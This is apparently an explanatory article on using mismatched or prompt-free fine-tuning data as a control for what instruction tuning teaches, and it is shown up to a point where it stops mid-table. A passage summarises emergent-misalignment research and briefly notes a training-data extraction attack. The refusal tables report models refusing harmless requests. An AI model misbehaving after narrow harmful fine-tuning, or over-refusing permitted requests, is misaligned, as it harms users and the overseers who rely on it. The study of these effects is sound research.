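# Mismatched prompt-response pairs as a control for what fine-tuning teaches

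## The question and how mismatched pairs test it

A mismatched prompt-response pair combines a prompt with a response that belongs to a different prompt. Researchers fine-tune a language model on such pairs as a control. The control run is the same as the main experiment except that the responses don't answer their prompts. If the resulting model behaves much like one trained on matched pairs, their shared behaviour did not come from the link between prompt and response.

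Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe. A language model fresh from pretraining may respond with another request, this time for a cake recipe, as though continuing a list. After a modest amount of further training on good answers, the same model lists the ingredients, explains the layers and stops. This improvement has two possible explanations. The further training may have taught the model to connect a request with its answer. Or the model could already make that connection, since pretraining text is full of recipes under their titles, and the further training taught it only what an assistant's answer looks like.

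*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts style a dominant perspective, and cites as support the finding that about a thousand examples are enough to produce a well-behaved assistant. That finding is indirect evidence, because each example still shows how an answer depends on a request. Mismatched pairs test the view more directly by removing that dependence from the data.

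### Training on responses

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, producing a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, here mostly prompts paired with responses. *Matched training* is the ordinary kind of fine-tuning, in which each response is paired with its own prompt.

Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response after that prompt, and it breaks up into one term per response token:

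−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The prompt's tokens supply context but usually add no terms to the loss. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, mask the prompt out of the loss, so their models train only to produce the answer. This masking makes mismatched pairs an effective control, because fine-tuning can then teach a model about prompts only through their usefulness in predicting responses, and a mismatch removes that usefulness. Even in matched pairs, much of the prompt's usefulness is in predicting the first few tokens of the response. Once a response has begun with "Tiramisu is made by", a model can predict a good deal of the rest without the prompt.

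The controls all depend on the difference between p(y | x), the probability of a response given a particular prompt, and p(y), its probability averaged over all prompts. A tiramisu recipe is rare among all the answers an assistant gives in a day, so its p(y) is tiny, but its p(y | x) is far higher when the prompt asks for one. Output that changes with the content of the prompt is *conditional behaviour*. Features that stay the same whatever the prompt, such as tone, layout and typical length, make up an *unconditional response style*, and a model can reproduce all of them with only a good fit to p(y).

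### An older test of the same kind

Researchers worried about systems that ignore half of their input long before chat assistants existed. In natural-language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018 two groups withheld the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. On six of ten datasets, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, the classifier scored 69.0% and the baseline scored 34.3%.

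Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67% on SNLI with a simpler classifier and traced the clues to how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers often used *nobody* or *never* to write a contradiction. To write an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as *dog* with *animal*. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long because workers added a purpose or a cause.

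A premise-blind score shows how much of a benchmark result can be achieved without the premise, but it does not show that a model given both sentences ignores one of them. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, so clues in the hypotheses had clearly inflated its overall score of 86.5%. But the model must have made some use of the premise to score as high as 72.7% on examples that the premise-blind classifier got wrong.

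Language models also leave clues when they write such data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on examples written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. The baseline is still used, for instance in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

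The idea is harder to apply to fine-tuned language models because they may have learned most of what they can do with a prompt during pretraining. Removing the prompt from the fine-tuning data would not remove that ability.

### What shuffled pairs teach

*Shuffled-pair training* gives each prompt the response of another example. Suppose the shuffle is complete, so that the response beside any prompt is a random draw from all the responses. The average loss is then

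average loss = H(Y) + average over x of KL( p(y) ‖ p_model(y | x) )

H(Y) is the entropy of the responses, the average of −log p(y), and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution after prompt x is from p(y). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest when p_model(y | x) = p(y) for every prompt. The best-fitting model's responses therefore do not depend on the prompt. Given a request for tiramisu, it returns a random assistant answer, and is as likely to write a cover letter as it would be after any other request.

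With matched pairs, the lowest possible loss is H(Y | X), the entropy of the responses once the prompt is known. This is lower than the minimum for mismatched pairs by the mutual information between prompts and responses. Mutual information is the average over matched pairs of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is how much a given prompt raises the log-probability of a given response.

All this describes where training ends up with unlimited data, and real runs may not get there. If a researcher shuffles a small dataset once and then trains for many epochs (passes through the data), each prompt is paired with the same wrong response in every epoch. A large network can memorise those pairs, and its output then depends on the prompt in a useless way. Reshuffling before each epoch makes memorisation much harder.

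A short run may also stop long before the endpoint. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,030 examples in batches of 64 for 5 to 20 epochs, or roughly 80 to 330 updates. They trained on responses without prompts, but a shuffled run of that size would be just as short. A base model learns to depend on context throughout pretraining. A few hundred small updates can change its tone and where it ends its responses, for all prompts alike, while leaving most of that dependence intact.

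*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) contains evidence that a uniform change like this can be useful. Its "shift adapter" adds one trained vector per layer to the model's internal state, the same for every input. Across 18 models, the adapter averaged 0.746 accuracy on question-answering and classification tasks, compared with 0.620 for the untuned models and 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. These tasks require a model to use the question, so the constant vectors must have preserved that ability. The experiment shows that such a solution exists, but the adapter was trained on matched pairs, so it remains unknown whether training on shuffled pairs would find it.

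If matched training beats shuffled training, the matched run may have taught the model something about how responses depend on prompts, or the shuffled run may have damaged a dependence that was already there. Scores for the untuned model help distinguish these explanations. *LIFE-VLR* (2026), a study of models that reason over images, reports all three scores for an adapter that reads a model's stored internal states. The untuned model answered 46.88% of questions correctly. Training an adapter on shuffled states raised this to 49.48%, and training one on correctly paired states raised it to 51.43%. Shuffling did no visible harm, and more than half of the total gain (2.60 of 4.55 points) did not depend on correct pairing. The benefit of correct pairing was much clearer when the question was withheld and the adapter could infer it only from the stored states. In that test, the paired version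 scored 26.17% and the shuffled version 18.03%.

### Deleting the prompt and the other variants

Instead of shuffling the prompts, a researcher can replace each one with an empty string, so the loss becomes −log p(y | empty prompt). This is *response-only training*, which Hewitt and colleagues call response tuning. A second paper from the same autumn, *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), tested the same method under that name.

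Deleting prompts and shuffling them both remove the information that links a response to its prompt, but they affect training differently. When prompts are deleted, the loss involves no real prompts, so it favours neither more nor less dependence on them. Training can still change how the model reacts to real prompts, because the same weights handle both cases. When prompts are shuffled, every real prompt is misleading, so the loss falls as the model's output depends less on them. There is therefore reason to expect a long run on freshly shuffled pairs to produce a model that ignores prompts, but no particular reason to expect this from a long response-only run.

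Deleting prompts is therefore a gentler test of what a base model can already do than shuffling them, which also tests how well those abilities withstand training on mismatched pairs. But with deletion, the model trains on one input format and is tested on another, so a poor result could reflect the unfamiliar format rather than a missing ability. Hewitt and colleagues' response-only models still did well, winning about 43% of comparisons with models trained on matched pairs.

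| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt deleted (response-only training) | All training signal about prompts | The responses and their style |
| Responses shuffled across the dataset | The link between prompt and response, topic included | The full set of prompts and the full set of responses |
| Responses shuffled within one topic or group | The link to the individual prompt | The link to the topic or group |
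| Random or constant responses | The link, and often the quality of the responses | The prompts, sometimes also the answer format and label frequencies |
| One part of the example mismatched | The information in that part, such as a task description or a worked example | All the other links |
| Prompts kept, completions changed | One property of the responses, such as harmful content | The prompts, and a response that fits each of them |

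Shuffling responses within a group is a finer test than shuffling them across the dataset, because a model that sees only cooking answers beside cooking prompts can still learn that a question about food calls for an answer about food. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) applies the idea outside chat, to a small network that imitates language-model agents. The control replaces each agent's recorded reasoning with that of another agent on the same date and in the same round, so the reasoning fits the general situation but comes from the wrong individual. The swap lowered performance by 4.54 points when the network predicted a single step. In autoregressive runs, where each prediction builds on earlier ones, the control scored 0.45 points higher than the correctly matched version. Matching each agent with its own reasoning therefore helped with single-step prediction but made no clear difference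 over a longer run.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) used random guessing as a baseline for instruction-tuned models on classification tasks. When training data were scarce, the tuned models scored 43%, guessing scored 42.6%, and an untuned model scored 30%. Without the guessing baseline, the tuned models' 13-point gain over the untuned model would have looked like evidence of understanding.

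Partial mismatches change only one part of what the model is given, for example by supplying a wrong worked example or another problem's reasoning trace. A milder method scrambles the prompt but keeps it paired with its own response. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) shuffled from a quarter to all of the words in each instruction and found that models trained this way sometimes did better on normal instructions than a model trained on clean ones. Shuffling removes word order but little of the topic, since a scrambled request for tiramisu still contains the word *tiramisu*.

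### Keeping the prompts and changing the completions

The last row of the table reverses the usual arrangement. Researchers can use it to test whether the content of the responses caused a change seen after fine-tuning, or whether any fine-tuning on those prompts would have done the same. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Work on this effect depends on the comparison between the two possible causes.

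In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues present a benchmark that covers eight models and thirteen harmful datasets. For each of the 104 combinations, they trained one adapter on the harmful completions and a control adapter on benign completions, in nearly all cases to the same prompts. Their score is 0 when misbehaviour stays at its level before fine-tuning and 1 when it reaches the maximum. The harmful adapters averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023, so the increase in misbehaviour is very unlikely to come from the prompts or from fine-tuning as such.

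Only 96 of the 104 control adapters have matched prompts, because the control for insecure code shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the harmful set. The only control that misbehaved badly, at 0.275, was among the eight unmatched adapters, and no other control exceeded 0.090.

This type of control cannot separate p(y | x) from p(y), because the benign and harmful completions all answer their prompts. A model that had become worse regardless of the prompt would produce the same gap as one that had learned when to misbehave.

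### How the link leaks back in

A mismatch control depends on breaking the link between prompt and response, but prompt information can return by several routes. Some responses restate their prompts. An answer that begins "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects" practically contains the question, and a model can learn from it how an answer follows from a question even though the prompt field is empty. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 look for such openings, found them in 99 of their 1,030 responses, rewrote those 99 and trained again. The response-only version of OLMo-7B then won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on matched pairs with the same rewritten responses, compared with 43.7% before the rewrite. Restatement evidently did not explain the response-only model's performance, though GPT-4 may have missed some cases.

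The chat template could also cue a base model to answer. It wraps each message in markers that name the user and the assistant, and similar markers may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The same group replaced the markers with the neutral letters A and B. The win rate of response-only Llama-2-7B went from 43.3% to 41.8%, so the wording of the markers explains very little of the result. Pretraining data are harder to rule out as an explanation, because many developers now mix instruction examples into them. The group therefore also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got much the same result.

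Shuffling can also give a prompt a suitable response by accident. A random shuffle leaves an average of one example in its original place, however large the dataset, and duplicates or generic replies add more matches. These matches hardly matter in a large and varied dataset, but they matter a great deal when there are few possible answers, because a response taken from another prompt will often be correct.

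Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, faced this problem in its sharpest form, with two possible answers per prompt. They took a small public model, trained one copy to write better code, and asked that copy to choose between pairs of ordinary words such as *jacket* and *tie*. A second copy of the public model then trained on 5,664 of those choices. It scored 51.22% on a coding benchmark although it had seen no code in this training. To find out whether the prompt-by-prompt choices carried the skill, the group built several controls on the same prompts:

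| Labels given to the control | Control's score | Lead of the true pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reassigned, with word counts and difficulty held equal | 45.88% | 5.34 points |
| Choices shuffled across all prompts | 46.19% | 5.03 points |
| The public model's own choices | 46.65% | 4.57 points |
| Random choices at the same overall rate (one run) | 45.12% | 6.71 points |

The strictest control reuses the same words the same number of times, and the group required it to agree with the true choices on half of the prompts. Half is the right target with two options because a control that never agreed would always give the opposite choice, and a model could learn as much from that as from the original. The 5.34-point lead has a wide 95% interval, from 1.22 to 9.60.

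Zhang and colleagues also restored the correct pairings in steps and measured how closely the direction of the second copy's internal changes matched that of the code-trained copy's. The similarity rose at every step, from 0.399 with no pairings restored to 0.460 with all of them restored, so the pairing carries information. But most of the similarity was present even with the pairings scrambled. Without the control, a researcher would have attributed all of it to the correct pairing.

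Marques and colleagues face the same difficulty with arithmetic. There are 81 sums of two single digits from 1 to 9. They fine-tune models on 57 of them under an invented rule and hold out the other 24 for testing. The rule adds 18 to the true sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. The control assigns the rule's answers to the sums at random. A model can't work out the held-out answers from such data, so the control's hit rate on them shows what chance and memory alone produce. The toolkit compares the hit rate of models trained on the rule with that figure instead of with zero. Some of its models have previously learned a fabricated answer for every sum. Where a fabricated answer equals the one the rule gives, the toolkit drops that sum from the held-out results, since a model could get it right without having learned the rule.

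## Fine-tuning on responses with no prompt or the wrong prompt

Two groups tested response-only training within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Hewitt and colleagues published first, in September. They used LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully selected prompts and responses that an earlier group had assembled to show how few examples an assistant needs. They trained two base models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, once on matched pairs and once on responses alone. They kept the chat template, so a response-only model saw an empty user turn followed by an answer.

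The best number of epochs may differ between the two methods, so the group chose it separately for each, using 56 instructions of their own. They then trained each model five times and compared the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. Such judges tend to favour long responses, so the group used the length-corrected win rate. In the table, 50% means a model did as well as its counterpart trained on matched pairs.

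| Base model | Win rate with no fine-tuning | Win rate after response-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% (standard deviation 0.14) | 43.3% (1.1) |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% (0.57) | 43.7% (1.7) |

The response-only models came close to parity. Using neutral template labels or removing restated prompts made little difference, but the second result is imprecise. Its win rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the five runs, so the average has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Restating the prompt could raise the win rate by a few points without this experiment detecting it.

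Win rates also give little information about what the response-only models lack. A model would win about 43% of comparisons if it equaled its rival on 87% of prompts and lost on the rest, or if it was slightly worse on every prompt. The rival was also not a strong assistant, since it was a small model fine-tuned on about a thousand examples. The second group collected ratings of individual responses, which are more informative here.

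### Human ratings of four newer models

An, Kim and Kim posted *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* in October 2024. They used four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The responses came from three datasets: Alpaca, with 52,000 responses written by GPT-4 in the version they used; Dolly, with 15,000 written by people; and LIMA, with 1,000.

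An's group removed slightly more from the training data than Hewitt's did. They dropped the entire user turn, including its opening marker, so the test prompts contained a marker that was absent from fine-tuning. They also trained for longer. Their ten epochs on Alpaca in batches of 64 come to about 8,100 updates, roughly 25 times as many as in Hewitt's longest runs, though they trained only a small adapter and Hewitt's group updated all the weights.

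Three undergraduates rated responses to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. They accepted 1% to 6% of the base models' responses, 81% to 97% after response-only training (depending on the model and dataset), and 86% to 99% after matched training.

Removing the prompts raised the share of unacceptable responses by 1 to 5 points with Alpaca, 2 to 6 with LIMA, and 7 to 13 with Dolly. The Alpaca runs were by far the longest, so the damage evidently doesn't build up with every update. This agrees with the theoretical expectation that a loss computed without real prompts doesn't steadily push the model to ignore them. This test is rough, because the three datasets also differ in the quality and style of their responses.

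GPT-4's ratings showed a similar pattern. On Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, the overall rating was 2.12 for the base model, 4.00 after response-only training and 4.22 after matched training. Head-to-head win rates were somewhat lower than Hewitt's, averaging 40.0% for the larger Gemma model and 37.6% for the smaller one. An and colleagues interpret the gap between the two Gemma models as a sign that more pretraining gives a model a better grasp of instructions. They may be right, but the models differ in size as well as in pretraining (8 trillion tokens against 2 trillion).

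The group also ran six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.9 before fine-tuning, 56.2 after matched training on Alpaca and 54.1 after response-only training. For Gemma-2-9B the averages were 64.9, 60.5 and 61.1. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the scores slightly while making almost useless chat models usable, so the improvement in chat did not come from added knowledge. The one large gap between the two methods on Llama was in grade-school mathematics, where the model scored 51.0 after matched training and 43.6 after response-only training.

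### What the pairing added

Training on matched pairs gave better results in both studies, and An's group looked for the reason using InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions that a grader can break down into separate requirements. One such prompt asked for five exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The Llama trained on matched pairs did this. The Llama trained only on responses wrote suitable questions with keywords in brackets, but put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

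| Base model | Requirements met, no fine-tuning | Response-only | Matched | Share of the gain reached without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 83% |

The last column divides the response-only gain by the matched gain. This ratio probably makes response-only training look more effective than it is, because a base model fails many requirements by not answering, and a model that starts to answer will meet the easy ones. A random-response baseline would help by showing how many requirements an answer to some other prompt meets by accident. Still, the remaining gap of 4 to 8 points appears in all four models, and it concerns conditional behaviour that pairs could teach, namely noticing a detail of the request and acting on it.

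An's group saw something similar in layout. When asked for typical topics in a computer science job interview, the Llama model trained on matched pairs produced a numbered list, while the one trained only on responses wrote a paragraph. Both had learned from the same responses, including lists, but only the model trained on matched pairs had seen which requests the lists answered.

### Refusals learned from responses alone

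Refusal is a harder test of conditional behaviour than general helpfulness, because a model must refuse some prompts and answer others. An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without prompts, and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They tested the models on four collections of unsafe requests and on harmless requests worded like unsafe ones. A larger language model classified each reply as a refusal or an attempt to help. It had labelled 98% of 120 trial cases correctly.

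These are some of the results with 500 refusals in the training data:

| Base model and ordinary responses | Unsafe requests refused, response-only | Unsafe, matched | Harmless requests refused, response-only | Harmless, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 88% | 92% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIMA | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 62% | 91% | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Alpaca | 49% | 89% | 12% | 24% |
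| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 45% | 90% | 14% | 34% |

Every response-only model in the table refused unsafe requests at least two and a half times as often as harmless lookalikes. A third of the training responses were refusals, so a model that had learned only p(y) would have refused about a third of all requests, harmful or not. The fine-tuning data could not directly show which requests to refuse, so the models must have relied on what they had learned about harm before fine-tuning.

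Part of this selectivity was present before any refusals were added to the training data, when the same five response-only models already refused between 21% and 42% of unsafe requests. The refusals also reveal something about the missing prompts because they give reasons. If a refusal says that the assistant cannot help with violence towards animals, for instance, a model can infer what the user must have asked. Rewriting the openings of LIMA responses, as Hewitt's group did, would not remove this information.

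Pairing mattered much more here than for ordinary requests, roughly doubling the refusal rate in the bottom two rows. One plausible reason is that ordinary text shows how a question leads to an answer, whereas what an assistant should decline is partly a convention its developers choose. Llama with LIMA is an exception. Its response-only version refused more unsafe requests than the matched version, but it also refused more than twice as many harmless ones.

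### Changing the style and source of the responses

LIMA, Alpaca and Dolly all consist of answers to requests, and an answer implies a question even when the question is missing. An's group therefore tried text that wasn't written to answer anything. They had GPT-4o pick an excerpt from each of 1,000 news articles and rewrite it in the tone of a friendly assistant. After training on these passages, Llama-3.1-8B gave sensible short answers to questions about how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette. Its overall GPT-4 rating was 3.24, well above the base model's 2.12 and not far below the 3.39 it reached when trained on Dolly's responses. The rewritten passages weren't ordinary news, but it is hard to see how they could have taught the model to answer a request for a recipe with a recipe.

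In another experiment, the group had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct revise every response in the datasets for clarity, structure and tone. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on LIMA responses alone, the model trained on the revised responses won 63.5% of comparisons with the one trained on the originals. With matched prompts included in training, the figure was 62.9%. For Dolly, the win rates were 66.1% without prompts and 68.8% with them. The judge thus favored the better style to about the same degree whether or not the models had been trained with prompts. Revision brought little or no gain for Alpaca, whose original responses were written by GPT-4.

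The effect also appears without training. A base model can imitate an assistant if its input begins with a few examples of prompts and good responses. An's group deleted the prompts from a list of four such examples, and two base models still scored about as well as with the full list and much better than with a template and no examples. No weights had changed, so the models must already have been able to answer requests.

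Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, removed the instructions but kept a link between prompt and response. They cut each of 80,000 web texts at a random point in its middle half, used the opening as the prompt, and had GPT-4-turbo write the continuation. A base model trained on these continuations learned to answer questions. Before training, Llama-3-8B continued a question about a server error as a forum post ("I have a server running Ubuntu...") and then repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. After training, it listed likely causes and steps to try.

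Training on machine-written continuations raised Mistral-7B's score from 3.73 to 7.29 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The group's most useful control was to train on the original human-written texts instead, after which Mistral scored 3.57, slightly below its starting point. The human-written endings also follow from their openings, so the gain could not have come from practice at continuing text coherently and must have come from something else in the machine-written continuations.

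The improvement apparently did not come from instructions hidden in the text. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and remove passages that resembled instructions or dialogue from a sample of 1,000, and the score hardly changed (6.28 before, 6.26 after). Nor did it matter when they removed about 7,000 of the 80,000 cases, in which GPT-4-turbo seemed to have summarised the text or guessed at what a user wanted instead of continuing. Mistral scored 6.87 after training on 10,000 continuations by Claude 3 Haiku, a model from a different company, and 6.75 after training on the same number by GPT-4-turbo, which is evidence against the idea that the judge was favouring prose like its own. The most likely explanation is still the chat-assistant style that these models carry into ordinary prose, though Xie and colleagues leave open how much of the improvement is imitation of style.

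The model was again weak at following exact requirements. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, their best Llama-3-8B scored 36.0, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 76.1. Most of this gap must come from other parts of Meta's training rather than from the missing instructions, because Llama-3-8B scored only 38.6 even after training on 300,000 instruction-response conversations from Magpie, another synthetic dataset.

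### The missing experiment with shuffled pairs

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test of shuffled-pair training on an open-ended instruction set. The closest work had other aims. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an attack that makes models reveal their training data. One step of the attack was to fine-tune existing assistant models for 100 iterations on question-answer sets with most answers moved to other questions. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) shuffles all labels in one condition, as a reference point for measuring how well a method separates clean from corrupted training data.

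The success of response-only training doesn't settle what a shuffled run would do. Suppose a dataset has N responses, and a model gives a prompt's own response the probability 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over the others. For large N, its average loss on completely shuffled pairs is then

average loss ≈ log N + log(1/ε)

On mismatched pairs, a model that ignores the prompt and gives each of the N responses probability 1/N has a loss of log N. If a model instead uses the prompt and gives the wrong responses a total probability of only ε, this adds about log(1/ε) to its loss. With natural logarithms, the increase is 2.3 for a model that is 90% sure of the right response and 6.9 for one that is 99.9% sure. The better a model understands prompts, the more it can lower its loss by ignoring them. The loss in response-only training doesn't include this extra term.

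How soon this pressure would show is harder to say, because early in a run the model can also reduce its loss a lot by learning the style. If an unfamiliar style adds 0.2 to the loss per token, learning it would reduce the loss on a 300-token response by 60, several times the loss added by using the prompt in the example above. A short shuffled run might therefore produce a model much like Hewitt's response-only ones. In a run of 8,000 updates, like An's on Alpaca, the model would learn the style early, and the remaining pressure would be on its use of the prompt.

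The test format also matters. Unlike a response-only model, a model trained on shuffled pairs has a request in the usual place during training, so if it learned to ignore requests there, it would ignore them in use too.

### Instruction data in pretraining

The main objection to the response-only results is that the base models' pretraining data may have included instructions paired with answers. A base model trained on millions of such pairs has in effect already had matched training, and response-only training might only elicit what the model learned from them.

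Some base models already answer questions without a chat template. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and counted how often they answered instead of continuing the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and the group called it a nearly pure base model.

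Qwen2.5-Math-7B also solved the most problems with no template, averaging 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.8% when given four worked examples first. Its pretraining data included chat-style question-answer data, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learned questions and answers as one continuous text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise says that the Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions well.

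Both response-only studies avoided Qwen, but the models they used may have the same problem. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), it cannot be ruled out that recent Llama and Mistral base models were trained on the output of other language models. An's group answered this objection by noting that if the pretraining data had contained much chat in their format, the base models should have responded properly before fine-tuning, and they almost never did.

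Liu's results give a reason to doubt this answer. When the group put the same questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its average fell from 38.2% to 0.0%. So a model can be pretrained on plenty of question-answer data and still fail completely in an unfamiliar format. A poor baseline is evidence against pretraining on that particular template, but it gives little evidence about pretraining on instructions in general.

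Two studies give similarly limited reassurance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in the chat template, and concluded that the chat format comes from later training. However, the researchers could still question the model in plain text, which is where Liu's findings suggest any earlier practice would show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that base models "do not reliably follow zero-shot instructions" (instructions without worked examples), so it gave them three examples before each question. These base models included Qwen2.5-7B, so a model that answers every mathematics question may still fail at less familiar requests.

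OLMo-7B is the best available evidence against the objection because its pretraining included no deliberate instruction data. Response-only training still brought it close to parity in Hewitt's study and to a 37% win rate in An's. In An's study, it also learned to refuse 68% of the requests in one set of unsafe requests, compared with 97% after matched training. The ability is therefore not limited to models whose developers planned for it, although OLMo did worse on refusals, where pairing mattered most elsewhere too.

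However, any model trained on web text has been trained on some questions and answers. An's group suggest that base models learn to respond from sources like Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that is common in pretraining data. LIMA took some of its examples from Stack Exchange, so a base model may even have been trained on some of those responses together with their original questions.

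The objection doesn't undermine the claim that fine-tuning need not teach a model to connect requests with answers, since it only proposes another source for that connection before fine-tuning began. It is a serious objection to the broader claim that any large body of text teaches the connection, because every model in the two studies learned from the modern web, and most of them from data that nobody outside the companies can inspect.

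A model with a very different pretraining corpus would help. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on English text from before 1931. Their filters missed some later text, from which the model learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, but the corpus should contain almost no modern chat logs. They fine-tuned the model on matched pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Further training with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge then raised its average rating for instruction following from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

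So a model can become a conversation partner without having seen any chatbot text in pretraining. Levine and colleagues used matched pairs and then preference training, so it is unknown whether responses alone would be enough. The model was rated 2.0 at the start of the second stage, so the pairs alone may not have made it a very good conversation partner. The cause may be the age of the texts, the many scanning errors in them, or the narrow range of the first pairs.

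Nobody appears to have repeated the response-only experiments on base models released in 2025 or 2026. Talkie, the 1930 model, would be an unusually good one to test first because the developers' model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a twin trained on modern web text with the same architecture and amount of compute. If response-only training worked on the twin but failed on talkie, its success would seem to depend on something in the modern web. If it worked on both, instruction data in pretraining would be an unlikely explanation.

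## Why training that ignores the prompt can leave prompt-following intact

The likeliest explanation for the success of response-only training is that it made answers in general more probable, while the preference for the right answer came from the base model. As a formula,

p_tuned(y | x) = p_base(y | x) · r(y) / Z(x)

The factor r(y) depends on the response and not on the prompt. It is large for text that reads like an assistant's answer and small for other text. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities after prompt x add up to 1, and it cancels out of the odds between any two responses:

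p_tuned(y₁ | x) / p_tuned(y₂ | x) = [p_base(y₁ | x) / p_base(y₂ | x)] · [r(y₁) / r(y₂)]

If fine-tuning favours the two responses equally, the last term is 1 and the odds stay exactly as the base model had them.

Suppose a model can write only a recipe, the name of a capital city, or a non-answer such as another question. Fine-tuning multiplies the non-answers by 0.01 and leaves both answers alone. After a request for a recipe, the probabilities change like this:

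| Response | Base model | Times r(y) | Divided by Z = 0.0595 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Name of a capital | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Non-answer | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.16 |

For a question about a capital, the first two rows trade places, but the arithmetic is the same. On both prompts, the chance of a right answer rises from 4% to 67%, through a factor that doesn't depend on the prompt. The chance of a wrong answer grows by the same multiple, from 1% to 17%, so the odds remain 4:1. Response-only training should therefore work well only when the base model already strongly prefers the right answer.

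The factor can also favour one answer over the other. If it quadruples the odds of a capital, the odds of a recipe fall from 4:1 to 1:1 after the recipe request and from 1:4 to 1:16 after the capital question, so they are still 16 times higher after the recipe request. If it multiplies the odds of a capital by 1,000, the 16-fold difference remains, but the model names a capital in almost every reply, and a reader of its output would conclude that it ignores prompts.

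Reinforcement learning can lead exactly to this formula. It often trains a model to maximize its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates a standard proof that the best possible result is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. If the reward depends only on the response, then r(y) = exp(reward(y)/β). No such theorem covers ordinary fine-tuning, so there the formula is only a hypothesis about what a modest amount of training does.

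### How shuffled pairs wear down the odds

Suppose the training set consists of the two prompts and their two answers, with the pairings reshuffled before every epoch. Each answer then follows each prompt half the time. The table gives the average loss on the recipe request, in natural logarithms.

| Model | Recipe | Capital | Non-answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3.91 |
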